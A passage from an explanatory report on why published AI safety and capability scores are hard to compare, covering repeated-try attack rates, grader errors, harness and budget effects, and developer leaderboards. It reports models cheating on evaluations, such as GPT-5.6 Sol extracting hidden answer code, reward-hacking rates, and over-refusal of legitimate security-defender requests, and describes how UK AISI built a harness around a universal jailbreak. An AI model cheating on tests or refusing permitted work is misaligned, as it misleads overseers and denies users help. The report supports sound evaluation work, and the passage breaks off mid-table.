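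The formula for converting a one-try failure rate into a many-try rate works for a single prompt but not for an average over many prompts. Suppose two chatbots are tested on the same 100 goals and each fails on 20% of single tries. The first always fails on 20 of the goals and never on the other 80, so its rate is still 20% after 49 tries. The second has a 20% chance of failing on each try at every goal, so after 49 tries it will have failed at least once on practically all of them.

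Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this when they repeated the Llama 2 experiment. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under each of 49 model settings. The one-try rate stayed at around 20% under nearly all the settings, but the rate over 49 tries varied. Under some settings, more prompts produced failures occasionally rather than almost never, which made at least one failure in 49 tries more likely. Converting one kind of rate into the other therefore requires a record of the individual tries, which studies seldom publish.

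The researchers also tested repetition by itself. They took 160 prompts from a study by Chu and colleagues and sent each one unaltered to a small version of Llama 2 up to 50 times. At least one response failed for 83% of the prompts. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 attack methods on the same model, most of them with a similar number of tries. The best method reached 88%, and many of the others stayed below 60%. Much of a sophisticated attack's apparent strength may therefore come from the number of tries.

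The two studies used different graders, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. Some of the 160 prompts are harmless, so the 83% includes some acceptable answers to ordinary questions. The 83% is also not comparable with the earlier 89% and 31%, which come from a different version of the model.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and none of these percentages describes a current system, but the same arithmetic applies to newer models. A new model that fails on only 0.1% of tries has about a one-in-three chance of failing at least once in 392 independent tries.

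Comparing a one-try rate with a many-try rate is a mistake, because they suit different questions. A one-try rate suits a question about ordinary users, who mostly ask once. A many-try rate suits a question about determined attackers, provided they can easily repeat a request and recognise a usable response among hundreds of others.

Counting rules can differ even when the number of tries is the same. Suppose a tester has three versions of an attack and ten goals. The first version works on four goals, the second on three others and the third on two more. If a goal counts as achieved when any version works, the rate is 90%. If the tester reports only the most successful version, the rate is 40%. Researchers have called both rates "Top-1". Some also tune their attacks on the same goals they later use for scoring, while others score them on separate goals, which is a harder test for the attack.

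Long conversations raise a similar problem, because every reply is another chance to fail. According to Business Standard, Anthropic gives a model a failing grade if it responds inappropriately at any point in a simulated conversation. If each reply had an independent 2% chance of failing, a conversation with five replies would fail about 10% of the time, and one with 20 replies about 33%. In real conversations the chances are not independent, because a user who escalates gradually makes later failures more likely. A rate per conversation is therefore not comparable with a rate per reply, and two rates per conversation are comparable only if the conversations are similarly long and the simulated users similarly persistent.

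### How a grader's mistakes change a rate

Even when two tests use the same goals and the same number of tries, the measured rates depend on the grader. A grader can miss a real failure, or it can count an acceptable response as one. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it catches. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly counts as failures. If a is the system's true failure rate, and each goal gets one try, the rate that a tester should expect to measure is:

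expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

The first term covers the real failures that the grader catches, and the second covers its false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show how two equally unsafe systems can appear different. In their example, both systems fail half the time, and the grader judges 80% of each system's responses correctly. The table shows this example with 1,000 responses per system.

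| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 500 | 500 |
| Real failures that the grader catches | 380 (TPR 0.76) | 450 (TPR 0.90) |
| Acceptable responses that it counts as failures | 80 (FPR 0.16) | 150 (FPR 0.30) |
| Measured failure rate | 46% | 60% |
| Correct verdicts | 800 | 800 |

The grader is more lenient with A's responses than with B's, so B looks 14 percentage points worse. A tester could truthfully report that the grader was 80% accurate on both systems and still mislead readers.

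When failures are rare, false alarms matter even more, because nearly all the responses are acceptable. Suppose two chatbots each fail on 1% of requests, and a grader catches 90% of the failures in both. If it wrongly flags 1% of the first chatbot's acceptable responses and 3% of the second's, the measured rates will be about 1.9% and 3.9%. The second chatbot will seem about twice as unsafe, and most of the responses flagged for each will be acceptable.

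Graders make different errors on different systems. Andriushchenko and colleagues, cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, found that both of their graders often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. Other researchers have found that AI graders favour responses from their own model, and that measured attack success falls as responses get longer. Extra length should not make a harmful answer harmless, so it is more likely that the grader's errors change with length. According to Business Standard, Anthropic wrote in a 13 November 2026 post on safety evaluations that an AI grader may pass a harmful response because it includes a warning.

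Grading errors can also differ between attack methods, which can distort comparisons of rates from different red teams. Some attacks cause a model to produce confused or invented text that a grader mistakes for real help. Such an attack will have a high success rate even though the attacker gets nothing useful.

If the error rates are known for each system, a tester can correct for them by turning the formula round:

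true rate = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For chatbot A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60, and for chatbot B (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60. Both come to 0.5, the true rate. To find the error rates, people have to judge a separate sample of responses from each system, which Chouldechova and colleagues say studies rarely do. When failures are rare, a small change in the FPR can also change the corrected rate a lot. With a measured rate of 2% and a TPR of 0.90, an FPR of 1% implies a true rate of 1.1%, but an FPR of 2% implies no failures.

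Some published error rates compare one AI grader with another instead of with people. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's model Claude assesses each conversation right after responding, to help find users who misuse it. On Claude Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier flags as potentially harmful, with a false positive rate of 1%. If the classifier would flag 1,000 of 100,000 conversations, self-assessment would flag 780 of those and 990 of the rest, or 1,770 in total. That may be a good way to choose conversations for review, but the total would be a poor estimate of how many contain misuse.

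All these figures depend on the definition of a correct verdict. Experts may disagree about whether a response is hate speech, or whether general advice on a crime counts as help. A claim that a grader is 90% accurate has no clear meaning until the tester has written down the success criteria.

### Harmless requests on a list of harmful ones

A test is flawed if its prompts don't belong in it, even if the grader is perfect. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts to represent 16 kinds of violation drawn from the usage policies of large AI providers. With a single try and no attack, the models they tested "failed" on 31% to 52% of the prompts overall, and on 80% to 94% in a few categories.

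Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that complying with many of them would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading. For example, one prompt in the adult content category asks how the subscription model of adult websites works, which is an ordinary business question.

The political activities category shows how much this can affect a conclusion. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% in this category on two of OpenAI's models and stressed that this happened despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the category's ten prompts with the policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Several prompts ask only whether the chatbot can do something forbidden, such as write campaign scripts, so it can answer "yes"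 without writing any.

The prompt that clearly broke the policy asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages. Llama 3, a later Meta model, refused it. A chatbot that refused that request and answered the other nine would have a measured failure rate of 90%, even though none of the nine answers would clearly violate the policy.

### Refusal as a stand-in for safety

Most studies of attacks on chatbots count refusing a harmful request as safe and complying as unsafe. This makes the test simple to score, but refusal is only a proxy for what most readers want to know.

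In its November post, Anthropic proposes a broader definition, under which a safety test should measure whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. This includes harm to users with no bad intent, such as someone who asks for the right dose of a drug. A wrong answer could injure that person, but a test that only records refusals would score it the same as a right one.

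The earlier example of a person with suicidal thoughts comes from the same Anthropic post, which says that "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). If 100 people told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and it declined to engage every time, its refusal rate would be 100%. A second chatbot that listened, gave no dangerous information and directed 90 of the 100 to human help would have a refusal rate of zero, although it is plainly safer. Anthropic calls this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a metric measures the behaviour the tester cares about.

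Some testers now measure that behaviour more directly. The research organisation Transluce simulated over 50,000 conversations between users in mental health crises and 77 variants of AI models, and assessed 14 kinds of behaviour. It found that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggle with less obvious ones, such as role play about suicide. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research that found chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to help. A refusal rate would not show either problem.

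Refusing harmless requests can also do damage. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, analysed 2,390 interactions from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders, so every refusal was a mistake. The model refused outright in 12.2% of conversations, and was 2.72 times as likely to refuse when a request contained words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload". The same sensitivity to words could look like good judgement on a test made up only of attackers' requests.

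For this reason, a refusal rate needs to appear beside the over-refusal rate. A chatbot that refuses half of all requests at random scores 50% on both, because it doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If an update raises our chatbot's refusal of harmful requests from 95% to 98%, the over-refusal rate shows whether the chatbot has become better at recognising harm or just more cautious. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic likewise asks researchers seeking grants to count both harm and over-refusal as failures.

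Comparing two chatbots is easy when one does better on both rates. If each does better on one, the reader has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is and how often each kind of request arrives in real use. The over-refusal rate also depends on which harmless prompts the tester chooses. In Campbell's data, the model refused 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure, 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software and none of those about reading system logs, so a tester who used only log requests would find no over-refusal.

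### When a ranking survives the errors

All measurements contain errors, and a practical reader may object that ranking the systems correctly is enough. If every system takes the same test with the same grader, the errors may affect all of them equally and leave the ranking intact.

The formula for grader error can be rewritten as FPR + (TPR − FPR) × a, where a is the true failure rate. If the grader has the same error rates on every system, and is more likely to flag a real failure than an acceptable response, a higher true rate always gives a higher expected measured rate. Suppose two chatbots have true failure rates of 10% and 20%, and the grader has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 on both. The expected measured rates are 18% and 26%, so the chatbots are still ranked correctly.

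However, the measured rates understate the difference between the chatbots. The second chatbot fails twice as often as the first, but its measured failure rate is only 1.4 times as high. A shared grader is therefore not enough to support a claim that one system is "twice as safe" as another. The gap has also shrunk from ten percentage points to eight, so sampling error can hide it more easily.

If the grader's errors differ between systems, the ranking is reliable only when the true gap in failure rates is large enough to outweigh those errors. With the error rates in the table above, chatbot A could fail on up to 73% of requests and still look no worse than chatbot B, which fails on 50%.

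Harmless prompts on the list can also reverse a ranking if some chatbots answer more of them than others. If every chatbot answers all of them, each rate rises by the same amount and the order stays the same. Suppose instead that 30 of 100 "harmful" prompts are harmless. One chatbot complies with 7 of the 70 harmful requests and answers all 30 harmless ones, for a measured failure rate of 37%. A second complies with 14 harmful requests but answers only 10 harmless ones, for a rate of 24%. The second chatbot looks safer, although it helps with twice as many harmful requests.

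If a goal counts as a failure when the chatbot fails on any try, two opposite rankings can both be correct, depending on the number of tries. Suppose one chatbot always fails on 10 of 100 goals and never on the others, while a second has a 1% chance of failing on each try at any goal. With one try per goal, their expected failure rates are 10% and 1%. From the eleventh try onwards, the second chatbot has the higher expected rate, and after 392 tries its rate is 98% while the first chatbot's is still 10%. Using the same number of tries for both makes their rates comparable, but the ranking holds only for attackers who try about that often.

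In at least one published case, changing the grader reversed the order of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues report that Andriushchenko and colleagues scored the same attack with two graders. A rule-based grader gave a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT grader gave 64% against Haiku and 36% against Sonnet. Because each grader scored both models, anyone who saw only one set of results could have believed that the grader's errors affected both models alike.

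This case involves old models and a single attack, so it does not show how often rankings reverse. It does show that using the same grader on two systems does not guarantee that it errs equally on both. The grader's error rates on each system would show whether it does. If the tester has not published them, a second grader that works differently is a useful check, and a ranking that holds under both graders deserves more trust than one based on only one of them.

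## How test conditions change a score

Changing the grader can change a model's score, and so can changing almost any other test condition, including the model version, prompts, harness, budget, safeguards and scoring rule. Two testers can ask the same model the same questions and publish different percentages without either making a mistake.

Many of the best measurements of these effects come from capability tests, which record what a model can do, such as repair software or break into a computer network. Developers and institutes use capability scores to judge whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

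### One model, several institutes

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore tested Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B as a trial of joint testing. One of their benchmarks, SQuAD2.0, consists of questions about short passages, including some that the passages do not answer. The institutes reported an F1 score, which is 100 for a perfect result and falls when a model gives incorrect material or leaves out correct material. The table gives the results from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

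| Institute | Worked examples in the prompt | Instructions | Model told to reason first | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | Basic | No | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | Basic | No | 77.5 |
| US | None | Detailed | Yes | 82.7 |

The UK and US institutes deliberately used different prompts to see how much the prompt mattered, and the US institute spent extra time refining its own. Their scores differed by 9.4 points, far more than the margins of error they reported (0.4 and 0.3 points). The US prompt differed in both its instructions and its use of reasoning, so the scores do not show how much each change contributed to the gap.

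On a second benchmark, of school arithmetic problems, unintended differences in testing put the institutes' scores more than five points apart. All three had given the model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step. After sharing their code and transcripts, they found that they had set different limits on response length and used different methods to extract the final answer. Once they aligned these, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the UK's 94.8% and the US's 96.4%.

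These results are dated, because Llama 3.1 is an old model and both benchmarks were already too easy in 2024. The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and run further joint tests. One measured how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

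In the network's third exercise, testers had two open models attempt hacking puzzles and changed one setting at a time. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that rewording the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect. The models could often work around a missing tool, so the result does not mean that tools are unimportant. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next words, lowered one model's success rate but hardly affected the other's.

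The measured success rates may be too low because of faults in the test environment, although better models might have found a way round them. The testers found signs of a fault, such as a missing file, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, the prompt gave the wrong name for a file, and four of ten attempts failed as a result.

A test from June 2026 comes closer to the situation of a reader comparing two published figures. The Singapore and Korean institutes gave AI agents routine office tasks and checked whether they leaked private data. The institutes used the same scenarios, three models, scoring criteria and grader, but each built its own software to run the test (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). The next table covers the six scenarios that Singapore designed, each run ten times per model.

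| Model | Fully correct (Singapore's software) | Fully correct (Korea's software) | Fully correct and safe (Singapore's software) | Fully correct and safe (Korea's software) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.3% | 41.7% | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| C | 50.0% | 43.3% | 23.3% | 26.7% |

Model B completed the most tasks correctly with Singapore's software and the fewest with Korea's. Its lead shrank from 35 points to about eight when runs had to be safe as well as correct. The two institutes used different limits on run length, versions of some tools, and ways for the agent to talk to a simulated user. They did not vary these one at a time, so their results can't show which mattered.

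An agent can also seem safe because it never got far enough to do damage. If it fails to send an email, it cannot leak a password in that email. Baek and colleagues therefore left out any safety criterion that the agent had no chance to break in a given run. Model A met 80.0% of the remaining criteria with Singapore's software and 87.7% with Korea's. But the institutes left out 2.1% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 12.8% in Korea's, so the two percentages do not cover quite the same situations.

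### Prompts, harnesses and service providers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, has compared several causes of variation in scores. It started with GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Popular testing programs word the prompt for these questions differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%.

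The differences between settings were not statistically significant, although The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* presents the six-point range as an effect of the settings. Six points on this benchmark is only about 12 questions, and Epoch saw similar variation when it repeated the test with identical settings. A reader who sees one model at 75% and another at 79% should therefore check how much each score varies between runs before looking for any other explanation.

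The harness has a clearer effect, at least for agents. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. A model capable of fixing a bug may still fail because its harness makes the right file hard to find or edit.

For open models, the company that runs the model can affect the score even more. Any company can host an open model and sell access to it, and testers often use such a provider instead of running the model themselves. Epoch tested the open model GLM-4.6 on GPQA-Diamond through 15 providers. According to The Decoder's description of Epoch's chart, the model scored about 80% with some providers and below 40% with others.

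Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. Others returned empty or incomplete responses. In a test of gpt-oss, one provider did not receive the setting for how much the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly would therefore score only 40% if half its responses never arrived. Epoch normally clears up such errors before it publishes a score, so the lowest figures reflect the provider's service more than the model, though they would still matter to that provider's customers. In a safety test, the same fault could make a model look better, because a grader looking for harmful content may count an empty response as safe.

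Some scores are less sensitive to test conditions. Epoch AI has also compared developers' own GPQA scores with its independent runs for leading models released between 2023 and 2025, and most matched closely. The largest discrepancies in Epoch's work come from agents, whose scores depend heavily on their harness, and from new open models, which providers often serve badly in the first weeks after release.

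### Two scores on one day

The clearest recent example of a harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by making moves. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many moves it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published two sets of results on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. With its Provider Adapter harness, the model also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses long histories so that they don't overflow. The table gives some of the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

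| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two widely reported scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results from each harness, at different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, switching harnesses changes the score by about 36 points. The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning, since Astra did better with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

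OpenAI had described the likely cause two months earlier, after an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the same benchmark. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in finding settings that raised its model's score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the explanation.

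Many readers then saw a comparison that mixed the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter beside Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, so Astra's score is eight times Sol's rather than nearly 13 times. Sol's 38.3% isn't directly comparable with Astra's scores either, because it comes from the public games and Astra's scores come from a set that ARC Prize mostly keeps private.

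### Time and token budgets

Testers limit how long an agent may work, usually by capping the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A higher limit lets the agent try more approaches and recover from more mistakes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test in which UK AISI had models attack simulated computer networks. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so a score from such a test is a lower bound on what the model can do.

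A larger token limit does not always help. In the network's third joint test, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes. One model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on the harder benchmark, but it was mostly repeating approaches that had already failed, and with more tokens it repeated them for longer. Seah and colleagues recommend first trying several limits on a similar model and choosing one beyond the point where extra tokens stop helping. They add that more capable models may need higher limits.

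Money is sometimes a more informative unit than tokens. If an agent breaks into a test network in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $20, an attacker who can keep trying would pay $400 on average for each success. OpenAI suggests that testers report this expected cost as well as the success rate, so that readers can judge whether a real attacker could afford it.

### What to do with a test when the model cheats

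Agents sometimes get the right result in a way the tester did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent harness (METR, 2026). In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

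METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person ten hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

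The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take people about ten hours. It solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%, so its time horizon is below ten hours. If the tester excludes the three cheated attempts, the rate is four out of seven, or 57%, and the horizon is above ten hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer still.

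Each rule can distort the score. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding those attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the confidence interval extends beyond five years of full-time work.

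METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Applying its usual rule to every model would make the scoring consistent, but it would lower the scores of models that cheat often more than those of models that rarely cheat. Prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. A gap between two time horizons may therefore reflect differences in how often the models cheat as well as in their skill.

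The same effect appeared with an earlier model, GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI's guidance, METR first estimated about 13 hours for that model, then about six once it stopped counting successes obtained by cheating. Comparing the 13 hours with Sol's 11.3 would make the newer model look less capable, but the two figures follow different rules. Under METR's usual rule, the figures are about six hours for GPT-5.4 and 11.3 for Sol.

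### Safeguards off, and versions that nobody can buy

Safeguards can lower a capability score because a refused task counts as a failure. Suppose a model can complete 40 of 100 hacking tasks, but with its safeguards on it refuses 90 and completes only four. The 40% measures what the model can do, while the 4% measures what a customer gets by simply asking. If one developer reported the 40% and another reported the 4%, the difference would reflect only that one of them had switched its safeguards off.

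A score with safeguards off helps developers decide how strong the safeguards need to be. The more tasks the unprotected model can complete, the more a safeguard failure would matter, and the more evidence the developer needs that the safeguards hold. For purposes like this, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one.

Neither the 40% nor the 4% predicts what a skilled attacker would achieve against the released product. To measure that, a tester has to leave the safeguards on and try hard to defeat them. OpenAI's guidance describes how UK AISI did this with GPT-5.5. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got prohibited help with every malicious request in the set OpenAI had supplied. They then built a harness that inserted the pattern automatically and kept it in place throughout long tasks. Testing with simple prompts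 alone could have made the same safeguards look much stronger.

Outside testers sometimes receive an early copy of a model, which raises a similar problem because the developer may keep training the model or change its safeguards before release. The final version can be safer or have new weaknesses. Results from an early copy are valuable mainly because the developer can still act on them. If testers find that an early copy helps with fraud in 15% of attempts, that result is a reason to fix the problem and repeat the test on the final version, not a failure rate for the product.

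Developers have also published scores for configurations that customers could not use. TNW reports that OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a test of hacking skill from 5.5% to 11.5% after publication, and that the higher figure came from a reasoning level OpenAI does not sell. OpenAI said it was looking into restoring the old figure. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version instead of the public one. Both examples involve capability scores, but a developer could just as easily publish a refusal rate from a version with stricter safeguards than the one its customers use.

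### The same conditions for all, or the best conditions for each

A tester comparing two models can run a controlled comparison, with the same harness and budget for both, or try to get the best out of each model with whatever harness suits it. Under OpenAI's guidance, the choice depends on the claim the test is meant to support.

| Claim | What the tester should do |
|---|---|
| A system is capable of a certain task | Use the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably put together |
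| One system does better than another | Keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, with one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance |
| A system's safeguards hold up | Use the strongest attack that a realistic attacker could mount |

A shared harness removes one explanation for a difference in scores. METR uses a common set of tasks, one scoring method and a few reusable harnesses for all the models in a batch, and it retested models when it moved to new software. ARC Prize likewise prefers its Standard harness for comparisons between companies. If one developer's model scores 60% and another's scores 50% with the same harness, readers at least know that neither had better tools.

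However, the same harness may not suit both models equally well, because developers train their models to work in different ways. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning throughout a task, so a harness that deletes it puts them at a disadvantage. A model that relies more on written notes might be affected much less. Identical settings can also affect models differently. In the network's joint test, the same rise in temperature hurt one model but not the other.

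OpenAI suggests its own Codex CLI, a program for coding agents, as one possible shared harness. The program is open source, so anyone can inspect it and run other companies' models in it. But a harness built by OpenAI is most likely to suit OpenAI's models, so a rival could reasonably object to a ranking based on it.

The case for testing each model under its best conditions is strongest when the test is meant to measure danger, since an attacker has no reason to use a poor harness. If a weak harness prevents a model from completing a hacking task, the low score may falsely reassure people. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide to automated capability tests, similarly says that a prompt badly suited to a model reveals little about what the model could do. It allows testers to vary the prompts and settings when they want to measure a model's full ability,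 but says that the scoring criteria and graders should always stay the same.

When testers customise the harness for each model, each score depends on their effort as well as on the model. If a tester spends four weeks building a harness for one model and two days on another, and the first model scores ten points higher, nobody can tell how much of the gap would remain after four weeks' work on both. Epoch warns that customising a harness also encourages testers to keep adjusting it until the score on that benchmark rises, whether or not the model would do better at anything else.

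A claim from Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, shows how much effort might matter. Strands says that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, reached 99.95% with the Strands harness. This is a vendor's claim about its own product and needs independent confirmation. If it is right, a tester could make Opus 5 look either far behind Astra or equal to it by choosing the harness for each.

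Testers can reduce the problem by running every model in several harnesses chosen beforehand. Suppose model A scores 60% in the first harness and 70% in the second, while model B scores 65% and 62%. A company that already uses the first harness should choose B, while a company free to use either should choose A. Someone assessing the danger from both models should use each model's better score, 70% for A and 65% for B, and bear in mind that a better harness could raise either figure.

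Running every test several times costs more, and OpenAI concedes that building the ideal harness for every model and task is impractical. ARC Prize has decided to publish both of its results for ARC-AGI-3, each labelled with the harness used.

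## Ranking developers on one shared test

Asking several developers' models the same questions under the same conditions removes many of the differences that make published scores hard to compare. Different questions can no longer explain a gap between models, but the grader may still make more mistakes on one model than on another, and a shared harness may suit one model better. The remaining doubts are mostly about how much a limited set of attempts can reveal and who chose them.

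### When OpenAI and Anthropic swapped models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI published its results on 27 August and called the exercise the first of its kind. Its tests covered jailbreaks, false statements, scheming (deceiving people in pursuit of a hidden goal) and the instruction hierarchy (which sources of instructions a model should prioritize when they conflict).

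Neither company's models came first on every test. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did well on the instruction hierarchy but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more false statements. Claude would therefore rank ahead on that test for a reader who worries most about errors, but perhaps not for one who needs answers.

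These models are now old, and the results are mainly of historical interest. The exercise also had no outside tester. Each company brought tests it had built while developing its own models, which may have given those models an advantage.

### FAR.AI and the price of a general failure

In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI tested four models with attacks assembled from more than 60 publicly documented techniques. Each model faced 1,000 attacks that software put together at random and 500 that experts guided. The attacks covered five areas of risk, including biological weapons and cyberattacks.

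FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area. UK AISI used the same term for an attack that worked on every request in its set, so the two organisations' findings are not comparable. FAR.AI also estimated what an attacker using its tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak. The table combines FAR.AI's counts with the costs from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

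| Model | General failures, random attacks | General failures, expert-guided attacks | Total | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

A model with a zero in this table may still have given harmful answers, because an attack that worked on 70% of the requests in an area would not have counted. FAR.AI did not assess whether the answers would have helped a real attacker.

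FAR.AI built the attack tools and the scoring itself, and its launch post does not identify who paid for the work. It also works with the companies it ranks. Gleave, its chief executive and an author of *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, says there that FAR.AI tests models before release for many leading developers. In its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI reports that it found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce them.

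Those are the two companies whose models had no general failures the following year. The repairs may have worked, and this history is not evidence of bias. But the two companies may also have had more practice than their competitors defending against the kinds of attack FAR.AI uses.

### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched a larger comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, although not every model has been run on every benchmark.

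One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task or score well on it. Gray Swan ran 20 models as agents in 25 scenarios and scored each model by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. According to iAfrica, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

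Gray Swan (2026) says in its press release that it funds its own public tests, has full editorial control over the findings and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. But it also tests models privately for AI labs, and it developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose own models appear in the tracker. The changelog for 2 December includes a "Meta credit" on the reward-hacking benchmark, with no explanation of what Meta contributed. It also includes Gray Swan's results for a version of an Nvidia model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

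Few organisations have both the skill to run such tests and no history of working for a developer, and NPR reports that potential conflicts of interest are common among outside evaluators. Readers can check whether an evaluator with different ties found the same result.

### Different tests, different winners

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has its own cheating test, CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was the most honest model on it, with a cheating probability of 11%. The next table lists CheatBench alongside two of Gray Swan's benchmarks and its November 2026 red-teaming competition.

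| Test | Lowest failure rate | High failure rate |
|---|---|---|
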